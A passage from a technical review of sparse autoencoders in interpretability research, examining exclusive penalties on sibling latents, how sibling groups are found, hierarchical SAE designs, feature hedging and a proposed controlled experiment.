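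The new penalty must apply even when the two latents don't fire together. A penalty restricted to atoms used together, like the one Nelson and colleagues tested, would vanish not only at $\alpha=0$ but also at $\alpha=1$, where the parent never fires with the child. The designer therefore has to know in advance which latent is the parent of which, because full absorption removes the co-firing that would normally identify them.

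## Where the groups come from and what wrong groups do

Penalties on siblings also require someone to specify which latents belong together. The third premise of the argument from exclusivity is that the groups are known beforehand or that an SAE can learn them. In many applications, the groups are known beforehand. Campbell and Allen knew which 11 dictionary entries were shifted copies of one molecule, and the groups in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* are regions of an image. But an SAE's latents are random, unlabeled directions before training, so there is no dog latent to group with a cat latent.

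Using the penalty to help find sibling directions looks circular, because one must already have found the siblings to group them. Huang and Liu (2015), in *Exclusive Sparsity Norm Minimization with Random Groups via Cone Projection*, note that the penalty isn't defined until someone supplies the groups.

Clustering methods such as k-means handle the same circularity. A cluster's centre depends on its members and the members depend on the centre, so the method starts from a guess and updates each in turn. This works if the guess is good enough. A designer could do the same with siblings, given a reliable sign that two latents belong together.

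Another option, used by the H-SAE, is to define the groups before training, for example by making latents 1 to 16 one group, and let the SAE learn the features in each. Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE with 361 groups of 16 on image models. Almost none of the children were more specific than their parents, compared with the half expected by chance, so the predefined groups did not produce meaningful families of siblings in that experiment.

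### Groups from an outside taxonomy

A designer can also copy the groups from an existing classification. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, train an SAE in the usual way and then use labelled examples to tie each concept on a fixed list to its own latent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, extend this to hierarchies. One of theirs comes from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and has 18 animals, six classes such as mammal, and two top-level categories. Training works as follows:

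1. The first SAE encodes the activation vector at the end of a question such as "How many years does a cow typically live?" It has one latent reserved for each animal, a few for the property in question, and 10,000 unreserved ones.
2. A softmax turns the values of the animal latents into probabilities, and the loss rewards a high probability for the labelled animal.
3. The program adds up the probabilities within each class. The class with the largest total becomes the label for a second SAE, which encodes the first one's reconstruction.
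4. A third SAE gets its top-level labels from the second in the same way.

The softmax makes all the latents in a level compete, because raising one probability lowers the others. Cow therefore competes with eagle as much as with antelope. The softmax also depends only on differences between values, so the losing latents need not be zero.

The correct animal latent had the highest value on 84% of questions, and the correct class latent on 87%. For 24 animals absent from the SAEs' training, the class was right on 64% of questions, compared with 26% for the best-matching latents of unsupervised SAEs. However, Guo and colleagues had first fine-tuned the language model on questions about the taxonomy itself, so these results don't show that an ordinary network has the same groups. When they removed the loss that ties latents to the taxonomy, accuracy fell to the level of randomly assigned latents.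 Neither of their taxonomies has more than 18 lowest-level concepts, and the method needs labels for all of them, whereas people use SAEs largely to find features that nobody has listed.

A network's families may also differ from those in a reference work. In one of Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies for CLIP, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and angels were grouped with birds. Some features also belong to more than one family. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with three parents. Each parent was active on most of the child's tokens, but only 11%, 38% and 5% of the parents' own activations coincided with the child's. Such a latent would belong to three sibling groups and compete with every member of each, just as "duck" would compete with "rice" if it were grouped under both birds and foods.

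### Absence of co-firing as evidence

Without labels, the obvious sign that two latents are mutually exclusive is that they never fire together. This is weak evidence when the latents are rare, as the dog and cat counts showed, and weaker still in a search over all pairs.

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents in 1,000 groups of 16 strict siblings, and each latent fires on one token in 10,000. There are about 128 million pairs of latents, of which 120,000 are siblings. In a sample of a million tokens, two independent latents fire together 0.01 times on average, so 99% of the unrelated pairs never fire together. Only about one in a thousand of the pairs that never fire together are siblings. The sample would need roughly 700 million tokens for siblings to make up half of those pairs.

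A comparison within the parent's tokens is more informative, but it requires knowing the parent. Researchers usually look for it by finding a latent that is active on most of the child's tokens. *CFM* (2026) does this for image patches with a threshold of 75%, the lowest value that avoided spurious children on inspection. Grandien and colleagues use a threshold of 90% and also drop latents that fire on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because estimates for those are unreliable. On CLIP, only about a third of a TopK SAE's latents ended up in any family. Absorption makes this worse by removing the co-firing that the test relies on.

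Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a large enough ordinary SAE recovers latents for both parents and children, so parents lost to absorption should return as the SAE grows. The proof assumes that exactly one child is active at a time in the data, and the training objective doesn't use groups. If the prediction is right, one could identify the groups from the trained SAE. But that SAE would already have separated the siblings, so an exclusive penalty would be much less useful.

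### Learned inhibition weights

Gregor and colleagues also proposed a second model, which learns the inhibition weights instead of fixing them in advance. It minimises

$$\sum_x \Big(\|x-Dz\|_2^2 + z^\top S z\Big), \qquad 0\le S_{ij}\le\beta, \qquad \sum_j S_{ij}=\alpha$$

over the codes, the atoms and the weights together, with nonnegative codes and a symmetric $S$. Every atom has the same budget $\alpha$ of inhibition to distribute, and no pair can receive more than $\beta$. Without the budget, the best choice would be no inhibition at all.

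Training alternates between updating the codes, the atoms and the inhibition weights. When the codes and atoms are fixed, the weights affect only the sum of $S_{ij}C_{ij}$ over all pairs, where $C_{ij}$ is the total of $z_i z_j$ over the data. Minimising this sum is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. The solution shifts inhibition from pairs that often fire together to pairs that rarely do. Gregor and colleagues then average the new weights with the previous ones.

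This rule would correctly remove inhibition between "dog" and "leash", but it is less suited to finding siblings. Suppose there are four atoms, for dog, cat, volcano and violin. Dog and cat have a total of 4 because they sometimes appear in the same passage, and every other pair has 0. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, any solution that inhibits dog and cat has a positive objective value. The program can reach zero by pairing dog with volcano and cat with violin, so it puts no inhibition between the two siblings. Inhibition also reduces the co-firing of the pairs it acts on, which makes the next update more likely to keep those pairs.

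Gregor and colleagues trained their model on patches from 13,233 photographs of faces. The model had 20 small filters, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a 48 by 48 patch, and learned inhibition between filters at different positions. To see what it had learned, they searched for sets of active filters with little mutual inhibition. The resulting images had facial features in plausible places, even though each filter covered only part of a patch. The weights had evidently captured which parts go together. The experiment did not test whether strongly inhibited pairs were alternatives to one another.

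Scale is a further difficulty. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms has about 8.6 billion pairs.

### Learning the links along with the features

Two systems from 2026 learn parents and children during training. Luo and colleagues' HSAE, which is different from the H-SAE, is a series of four SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents each. Every 5,000 steps, the program gives each latent a parent, which is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder weights. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Training then continues with these links, using the loss term that draws a parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's. The program also replaces some parents' contributions, chosen at random, with those sums.

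On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the average probability that a parent was active when its child was active was 77% for HSAE, against 66% when Luo and colleagues trained the SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by the same rule. On a layer of Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%. Luo and colleagues also counted mismatches between each parent's state and the prediction that it is active whenever at least one child is. This measure was 21.3 for HSAE, 24.2 when the links stayed fixed after an early stage, and 36.1 for the separate SAEs. Revising the links during training therefore helps, as revising the clusters does in k-means. On a standard benchmark, the largest SAE also had half as much absorption as an ordinary SAE (8% against 16%).

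However, nothing in HSAE makes siblings compete. Luo and colleagues report that siblings fire together no more often than in ordinary SAEs, and they attribute this to the ordinary sparsity penalty, which treats siblings like any other pair. The links depend on similarity, so they group related features whether or not the features are mutually exclusive. For example, one parent for language had children for writing, written material, reading and text content.

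Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into a single SAE, the Tree SAE. They arrange its latents in layers and give each latent a parent in a lower layer, or none. If latent $i$ has parent $p$, its coefficient is

$$z_i^* = z_i\,\mathbf 1(z_p^*>0)$$

so a child can be active only if its parent is. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on, which forces the parents to reconstruct as much as they can without their children.

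The program periodically reassigns children that have not fired for 10 million tokens. It allocates them according to the total loss on the tokens where each parent is active, dividing the children so that the smallest loss per child is as large as possible. With four children and two parents whose losses are 12 and 4, the first parent gets three children and the second gets one. A latent's siblings are therefore whichever latents the program has assigned to the same parent, and training has to give them related meanings.

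Cao and colleagues checked the pairs with a linear *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect when the child is active. In a valid pair, the atoms of both parent and child should be among the five that best match the probe's direction. On GPT-2 small, a larger share of pairs passed both this test and the co-firing test in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. Cao and colleagues argue that both tests are necessary. Co-firing alone made the time latent look like a parent of political words. Similarity alone can also mislead, as when a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the probe for a "Monday" latent better than the time latent did. Methods that pair latents by similarity, such as HSAE, could make this kind of mistake.

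The Tree SAE has no competition between siblings either, since the rule allows all of a parent's children to be active at once. Even so, siblings fired together at an average rate below 3%, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign of diversity among the children. But they give no chance level for comparison, and two independent children each active on 6% of their parent's tokens would have a Jaccard overlap of about 3%. They also acknowledge that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other SAEs and still contain some unrelated pairs.

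### Random groups

Huang and Liu suggest dividing the variables into groups at random when no grouping is available. They prove that if $s$ variables matter and $s$ is at least of the order of $m\log m$, where $m$ is the number of groups, every group probably receives a similar number of these variables.

This is almost the opposite of finding siblings. The theorem needs more relevant variables than groups, so a typical group contains several, while exclusivity allows at most one. With 30 active atoms, the rule of thumb of roughly $s/\log s$ groups gives about nine groups, with more than three active atoms in each. Using many small groups would not bring siblings together either. Dividing the 16,000 latents of the earlier example into 1,000 random groups would put only about 110 of the 120,000 sibling pairs in the same group.

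Random groups can still improve predictions. Huang and Liu added the exclusive lasso to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. On synthetic data with one relevant variable per group, the true groups gave the best accuracy. Random groups did slightly worse, but better than two versions without groups. On eight of ten real data sets, random groups gave the best accuracy of four methods, though they never beat the next best by more than two percentage points. A gain from an exclusive penalty is therefore not evidence that its groups are right.

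### The cost of a wrong group

Suppose "dog" and "leash" have perpendicular atoms and a token contains both, each with an input of 1. The two features are compatible, but a method based on co-firing could easily make them siblings under "pets", just as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" were children of "tennis". The table gives the code for dog and leash and the squared error.

| Rule | Separate groups | One shared group |
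|---|---|---|
| Exclusive lasso, $\lambda=1$ | (0.5, 0.5), error 0.5 | (0.33, 0.33), error 0.89 |
| Top-one selection | (1, 1), error 0 | (1, 0) or (0, 1), error 1 |

When dog and leash are wrongly placed in the same group, the exclusive lasso weakens both features, and top-one selection deletes one. Training can then reduce the error by changing the atoms. An atom halfway between dog and leash reconstructs the token exactly, with a coefficient of 1.41. Its exclusive lasso penalty is 1, compared with 2 when separate dog and leash atoms reconstruct the token exactly. The wrong group therefore restores the incentive to merge common pairs, which separate groups removed for dog and brown.

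The atoms shift even if the two features usually occur apart. Suppose a group has only two atoms, and 40% of the tokens with a dog or a leash have only the dog, 40% have only the leash and 20% have both. With top-one selection, the true atoms give an average squared error of 0.2. Keeping one true direction and tilting the other 22.5 degrees towards it lowers the error to 0.12, the best a pair of atoms can do. If only 5% of the tokens have both, the best tilt is still about 6 degrees. With a third atom in the group, the SAE can keep both true directions and add a merged one for "dog with leash". The dog latent is then off whenever a leash is present, much as a parent's latent is off under absorption.

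The opposite mistake does less harm. If dog and cat really are exclusive, putting them in separate groups causes no reconstruction error and only loses any benefit from their competition. A designer who is unsure whether latents are exclusive should therefore leave them ungrouped. HSAE's results are consistent with this, since its mismatch measure rose from 21.3 to 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent.

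A strict rule also makes wrong groups harder to detect. If "dog" and "leash" are in the same group, top-one selection prevents the two latents from firing together, so their overlap is zero whether or not they belong there. A more informative check is to train a second SAE with random groups of the same sizes and see whether it does worse. This control is similar to Zhang and colleagues' random sets of siblings.

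## Experiments with competing and exclusive features in sparse autoencoders

No one appears to have published an SAE with an exclusive penalty across sibling latents. Of the three closest experiments, one uses an encoder that keeps a single child per parent, another makes the regions of an image compete for a latent, and the third trains an ordinary SAE on synthetic data with mutually exclusive siblings.

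### One child per parent

The H-SAE applies top-one selection to every group of siblings. As Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe it, the encoding has four steps:

1. A TopK SAE keeps its 32 largest top-level latents, which act as parents.
2. Each active parent $j$ projects the activation vector into a small subspace of its own. The subspace has 4 dimensions if the parent has 16 children and 8 if it has 64.
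3. A small SAE inside that subspace keeps the child with the largest value and drops the others.
4. The reconstruction adds the parents' atoms to the children's contributions, projected back to full size.

In symbols, with $V_j$ for the projection into the subspace and $U_j$ for the projection out of it,

$$\hat x = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

The one-child rule makes such small subspaces workable. Sixteen directions in 4 dimensions are heavily dependent on one another, so a code that used several at once could be ambiguous. If only one is active, the directions can be told apart as long as no two lie on the same line, as with a single exclusive group.

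The rule is closer to "exactly one" than to "at most one", because every active parent keeps a child and no threshold turns the group off. The child's coefficient can still be close to zero. In an H-SAE for Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors, the word "Queen" activates a parent for "king" at 0.53. The child that this parent keeps, for words like "crown", has a coefficient of −0.0009. (The encoder lets slightly negative values through.)

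For the main experiment, Muchane and colleagues collected 1 billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. They compared H-SAEs with TopK SAEs that also keep 32 latents. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better at every reported size. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation.

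The H-SAE's latents also depended less on language than the standard SAE's. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, took the eight strongest latents at the last token of each version, and counted the latents that appeared in only one of two languages. For English and French, the count was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the standard SAE, so the two languages shared 3.8 of their eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The overlap was larger in the H-SAE for all six language pairs.

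On the first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Two other parts of the design probably explain this better than the one-child rule. A child latent can be active only when its parent is, so it cannot fire in the parent's place. The loss also includes a tenth of the squared error from reconstructing the vector with the parents alone, which favors keeping each parent's coefficient at full size.

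The earlier calculation for the token $p+c$ shows how strong this second effect is. If a share $\alpha$ of the parent's direction moves into the child's atom, the parents-only error grows by $\alpha^2$. With the H-SAE's weights of 0.1 for that error and 0.001 for the l1 penalty, the loss is lowest when $\alpha$ is about 0.005, so almost no absorption occurs. The result would be the same if the parent could keep several children.

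Extra capacity is a simpler explanation for the better reconstruction, and one that Muchane and colleagues themselves expected. Gemma 2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries. A standard latent has an encoder vector and an atom, or 2 × 2,304 parameters. In an H-SAE with 16 children per parent, the two projections add another 8 × 2,304 to each parent. The H-SAE therefore has about five times as many parameters as a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents. It also uses up to 64 coefficients per token instead of 32.

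The ablations do not separate the effect of the one-child rule from the effect of this capacity. Muchane and colleagues ran them on whitened unembedding vectors for 186,032 tokens, with 2,048 parents and 32 children each. They removed the l1 penalty, a penalty that pushes each top-level latent's encoder vector towards right angles with the other latents' atoms, or both. Judging by eye, they saw no obvious loss of quality, but when they skipped the whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. No run allowed a parent to keep two children, and no standard SAE had the same numbers of parameters and coefficients as the H-SAE.

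One useful control would keep the small subspaces but drop the choice between children. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides the components for this control, with each feature represented by a block of directions. The encoder keeps the blocks with the greatest Euclidean length and does not penalize mixtures of directions within a block. If an H-SAE with such blocks learned equally good parents, the benefit would come from the subspaces. Comparing reconstruction error would not be fair, since each block would use four coefficients where the original H-SAE uses one.

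The learned families suggest that the rule alone does not make concepts exclusive. One parent for question words has children for "What", "Where" and "Who", and no single token is more than one of these. But a parent for airports has children for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport. A passage about a large American airport could involve all three, and the encoder has to drop two of them.

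### Image regions that compete for a latent

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* adds an exclusive penalty to an SAE. The penalty's formula comes from Yoon and Hwang (2017), who define a group penalty and an exclusive penalty on the columns of a matrix. The effect depends on what the rows and columns represent.

The SAE, called S²AE, learns from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. Before the penalty applies, a clustering step divides each image into regions of patches that are close together and that the model's attention links. Let $s_{gj}$ be the Euclidean length of latent $j$'s activations over the patches of region $g$. With $N$ latents, the exclusive penalty is

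$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_g s_{gj}\Big)^2$$

The sum inside the square runs over regions, so regions compete for each latent. Sibling latents do not compete for a token. An image with two one-patch regions makes the difference plain, if every activation is 1 and we leave out the factor $1/N$:

| Active latents | Penalty | Do siblings fire together on a patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat both on region 1 | 2 | Yes |
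| Dog on region 1, cat on region 2 | 2 | No |
| Dog on both regions | 4 | No |

The penalty is the same for the first two cases, although only the first violates sibling exclusivity. It is highest for a picture of two dogs, which does not violate it. A penalty on siblings would have to sum over the latents in a family, separately for each patch or token.

The experiment is still informative about training with an exclusive penalty. Its main measure is the overlap between the patches on which a latent fires and the best-fitting region, calculated as the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. At layer 15, the average was 0.516 for the ordinary SAE and 0.594 for S²AE. Across the four layers tested, S²AE used 180 to 215 latents per token instead of 256 and still explained more than 99% of the variance.

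A separate ablation tests the exclusive penalty and a group penalty, which encourages the patches of one region to share latents:

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement between patches of a region |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty accounts for the whole improvement in overlap. However, the overlap score and the penalty use regions from the same clustering procedure, so the improvement partly confirms that training reduced the penalty. The exclusive penalty also more than halved the agreement within regions, possibly because a latent can reduce the penalty by firing on fewer patches of its own region.

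The effect on meaning was mixed as well. At layer 15, the proportion of interpretable latents that responded to both images and text fell from 68% to 40%. Among those, the proportion with matching meanings in the two media rose from 32% to 35%. Latents with matching meanings therefore fell from about 22% of the total (68% × 32%) to 14% (40% × 35%). The same calculation gives a small rise at layer 5.

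S²AE replaces each activation with 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not before applying its penalties, which would also be useful for siblings. In a sibling group with $n$ active members, the exclusive lasso would become $n^2/2$. The mixture of 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat would then have a penalty of 2, compared with 0.5 for dog alone, whereas the ordinary exclusive lasso gives both 0.5. The penalty for a stray activation of 0.1 in an otherwise empty group would also rise from 0.005 to 0.5, which favors switching the group off.

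This version is no longer convex, and it does not remove shrinkage. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so S²AE uses a *straight-through estimator*, which computes the gradient as if the replacement had not happened. For siblings, the gradient would pull every active coefficient down with a force proportional to the number of active siblings. It would pull down a sibling that is active alone with the same constant force as an l1 penalty.

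### Exclusive siblings in the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build exclusivity into the data but not the objective. Their standard benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees that extend three levels below the root, with four children per parent. All siblings are mutually exclusive, which makes 2,688 groups of four. About 34 features are active in an average activation vector.

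They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these vectors and compared each latent with the true feature whose direction it matches best. The *F1 score* combines the proportion of the latent's firings that are correct with the proportion of the feature's firings that the latent detects. A perfect latent scores 1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average, about 0.88. Their loss also measures how well the first few latents reconstruct the input without the rest.

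Supervised linear probes did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one on labelled examples for each of the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout can therefore recover nearly all the information about those features, but ordinary SAEs miss some of it even when siblings exclude one another perfectly.

The experiments don't show whether exclusivity made the task easier or harder, because siblings are exclusive in every version of the benchmark. The ablations change the number of dimensions, the strength and pattern of correlations between features, how often features fire, and how much their strengths vary. Another ablation uses trees with two children per parent and six levels, which changes group size and depth together. The ranking of the SAEs stayed much the same throughout. The standard benchmark also contains 5,504 features outside the trees,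 but comparing them with the siblings would not isolate the effect of exclusivity, because the features in the trees seem to be the most common ones.

A second difficulty is that the SAEs have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width deliberately, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. The F1 score does not count the missing features, but they can distort the latents that exist. A group of four siblings may have latents for only one or two of its members.

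For future work, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a "soft" form of exclusivity based on a softmax, which would make the data resemble the convex mixtures of Fel and colleagues. Siblings would share the activation in graded amounts, instead of one sibling being chosen at random. An experimenter could scale the softmax inputs to vary the data gradually between even mixtures and nearly strict exclusivity, and measure how much error a one-sibling rule causes as the second premise becomes less accurate.

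Zhang and colleagues tested how the encoder of a trained SAE for Pythia-160M responds to several sibling features at once, which breaks their exclusivity. They took stored activation vectors for single children, combined one to four of them, and passed the results through the encoder. The activation along the parent's direction rose with the number of children, with a rank correlation of 0.96 at layer 6. Simple addition would produce this increase if each child's vector contains some of the parent. The test does not measure how often a language model represents several siblings at once.

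### Siblings without a latent

An SAE with too few latents can mix a missing feature into the latents it has. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *hedging* and demonstrate it with two perpendicular features, A and B, and an SAE with a single latent. A fires on 25% of the data, and the experiments vary how B depends on A.

| Relation | B fires, given A | B fires, given no A | Share of B in A's latent |
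|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| B is a child of A | 20% | 0% | Positive, about a quarter of A's share |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Positive with a weak l1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Negative, even with a strong l1 penalty |

A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent fires exactly when A does and always at the same strength. The SAE's constant offset then takes the average of the data without A, and the latent's atom has to supply the difference between the average with A and the average without it. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two directions, this difference is

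$$d_A + \big[\,P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{no } A)\,\big]\, d_B$$

The share of B in the four rows is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. In the second row, the trained latent's share of B is somewhat higher than 0.2, probably because its encoder also starts to respond to B.

A stronger l1 penalty does not remove the negative share, because a negative encoder entry can only lower the latent's value when B appears, which never increases the l1 term. With a positive correlation, the mixed latent sometimes fires on B alone. This increases the l1 term, so a strong enough penalty corrects the atom.

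An SAE with two latents, no groups and no exclusive penalty recovered both features perfectly when they were negatively correlated. The features were only partly exclusive, since B still fired on 10% of the data that contained A, but the result agrees with the calculations showing that exclusive siblings are an easy case for the l1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found in their earlier work on absorption that an SAE also recovers four perpendicular features that fire independently. An exclusive penalty could not improve recovery in examples this small.

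Hedging hardly matters for siblings that have no parent in common. For example, if "cat" has no latent, occurs on one token in a thousand, and never occurs on the same token as "dog", the formula gives the dog atom a cat share of about −0.001.

A common parent makes the effect far larger. Let dog, cat and horse be equally frequent, and let the SAE have latents for "animal" and "dog" but none for the other two. If the animal latent fires on every animal, its atom takes the average of the tokens that the dog latent doesn't cover, and the dog atom has to cancel the excess:

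$$\text{animal atom} = p + \tfrac12 c_{\text{cat}} + \tfrac12 c_{\text{horse}}, \qquad \text{dog atom} = c_{\text{dog}} - \tfrac12 c_{\text{cat}} - \tfrac12 c_{\text{horse}}$$

If the three species have perpendicular directions of equal length, the dog atom is 35 degrees away from the true dog direction. An exclusive penalty cannot correct this, because cat and horse have no coefficients to compete with dog's. A narrow SAE can therefore learn a badly wrong direction for a sibling feature even when its code satisfies the exclusivity rule.

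The H-SAE's loss has a related effect. Its parents-only term trains each parent to reconstruct the vector without its children, and the best single atom for this is $p+m$, the parent plus the average of the children. The children can then make up the difference exactly. The term therefore discourages absorption and also favours one of the two parents that the perpendicularity conditions do not distinguish.

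To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to each of several trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. If the old latents had absorbed parts of the features that the new latents now represented, the old atoms should move along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2b, this movement was greater than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536, and it was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

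This measure doesn't distinguish positive shares from negative ones, or children from siblings. Chanin and colleagues traced only one case in detail, and it looks like a parent and child. The new latent responded to style sheets in web page code, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that links a page to style sheets and other files. Hedging between exclusive siblings remains a prediction from the small examples.

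### Competition without sibling groups

In some SAEs, latents compete because their atoms overlap, regardless of what the features mean. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents one such SAE, BeFOND, whose encoder works in repeated steps. In each step, an active latent can reduce the evidence for other latents that would explain the same part of the activation vector. This would help in the earlier example of a token containing a cat and the colour brown, where top-one selection picks the dog unless we subtract brown first.

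On synthetic data, BeFOND recovered the true atoms better than the comparison SAEs at every level of overlap. Removing the competition between latents made recovery worse as the features overlapped more.

This kind of competition would already act on siblings. If each child's atom has absorbed the parent's full direction, and parent and child have equal strength, the atoms for dog and cat have an inner product of 0.5, while atoms for unrelated features in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. An encoder that responds to overlap would therefore make absorbed siblings compete strongly, even if no one specified the groups. An exclusive penalty would justify its extra assumptions only if it did better than such an encoder.

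A more elaborate encoder can also do harm. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction further, but their latents matched the true features less well because the SAEs had overfit to chance overlaps between features. A test of sibling competition should therefore measure the atoms directly, since similar overfitting could also lower reconstruction error.

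In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren try to reduce absorption by dividing the latents into five groups and halving the penalty from each group to the next. The penalty is a form of group sparsity, so it does not encourage latents in the same group to exclude one another.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes exclusivity while keeping everything else fixed. A direct test would need four conditions, with exclusivity either present or absent in the data and either present or absent in the objective. If $R$ is the average cosine similarity between the siblings' true directions and their matched atoms, the results would fill this table:

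| Data | Ordinary objective | With an exclusive penalty on siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings fire independently | $R_{00}$ | $R_{01}$ |
| Siblings exclude one another | $R_{10}$ | $R_{11}$ |

The difference $R_{10}-R_{00}$ is the effect of exclusivity in the data alone. On exclusive data, the penalty adds $R_{11}-R_{10}$. To find out whether it helps because the siblings are exclusive, one has to subtract its effect on the other data:

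$$(R_{11}-R_{10})-(R_{01}-R_{00})$$

If the penalty helps equally in both rows, this quantity is zero and the improvement must have another cause, such as the separate threshold that the exclusive lasso gives to each group.

The two data sets should differ only in which features fire together. Plascencia points out how easily a design can violate this. In that study, making one feature the child of another also cut its frequency from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024, so the effects of nesting and rarity cannot be separated. Plascencia's independent version has 256 features, each firing with probability 1/32. To make an exclusive version without changing these frequencies, one could arrange the features in 64 groups of four, activate each group with probability 1/8 and then choose one member at random. The average number of active features would still be eight. Siblings would never fire together in the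 exclusive version, while about 30% of the independent samples would contain at least one pair of siblings firing together.

Plascencia's SAEs recovered almost none of the features, so any effect of exclusivity might not be visible in those results. The examples with two or four features have the opposite problem, since ordinary SAEs already succeed on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark lies between these extremes. Its program can switch exclusivity on or off for each parent and adjust the firing probabilities so that exclusivity leaves the features' frequencies roughly unchanged.

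The SAEs also have to match in width and in the number of active latents. An exclusive penalty usually makes codes sparser, and the added sparsity alone could change the atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that adjusts a penalty's weight during training until the average number of active latents reaches a target, and the same method would work here.

The experiment needs to test width separately because of hedging. It could use one SAE with 4,096 latents and another with 16,384, enough for every feature. In Plascencia's study, doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the proportion of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger change than nesting or the penalty weight produced. If exclusivity had an effect only in the narrow SAE, that effect would probably involve hedging.

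Assigning latents to groups is easier with synthetic data, because the true families are known. The SAE could start from the true dictionary, with each family's children as a group and the parent outside it, to see whether training moves the atoms away from it. The hedging study did this for a toy family of one parent and three children. Its children fired independently, so two or more were active on about 6% of the parent's data. Starting from the true dictionary tests only whether that solution is stable. A second set of runs would have to start from random atoms with fixed groups, and a third would use random groups of the same size.

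Theory suggests that exclusivity in the data will make little difference when the siblings are rare. For $K$ equally common exclusive categories, Dorrell shows that the stability condition holds at every angle between their directions if the proportion of data with none of them is at least

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

This is one third for groups of four. For features that sometimes fire together, it is enough that the frequencies of all the others sum to at most one half, provided each fires alone at a typical strength. Four rare siblings easily meet both conditions, so $R_{10}$ and $R_{00}$ should be close unless the difficulty lies in training or in the other features present.

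The experiment would need little compute. Training one SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 processor, so five runs of each of the four conditions would take five to seven hours. The wider SAEs and the control groups would add to this time.

With a real language model, an experimenter can add or remove the penalty but cannot make sibling features exclusive or independent, and doesn't know their true directions. Experimenters usually rely on benchmark scores instead, such as how well a single latent detects a labelled concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these scores vary so much between training runs that small differences between SAEs are hard to detect, so a comparison on real activation vectors would need many more runs per condition than the synthetic one.
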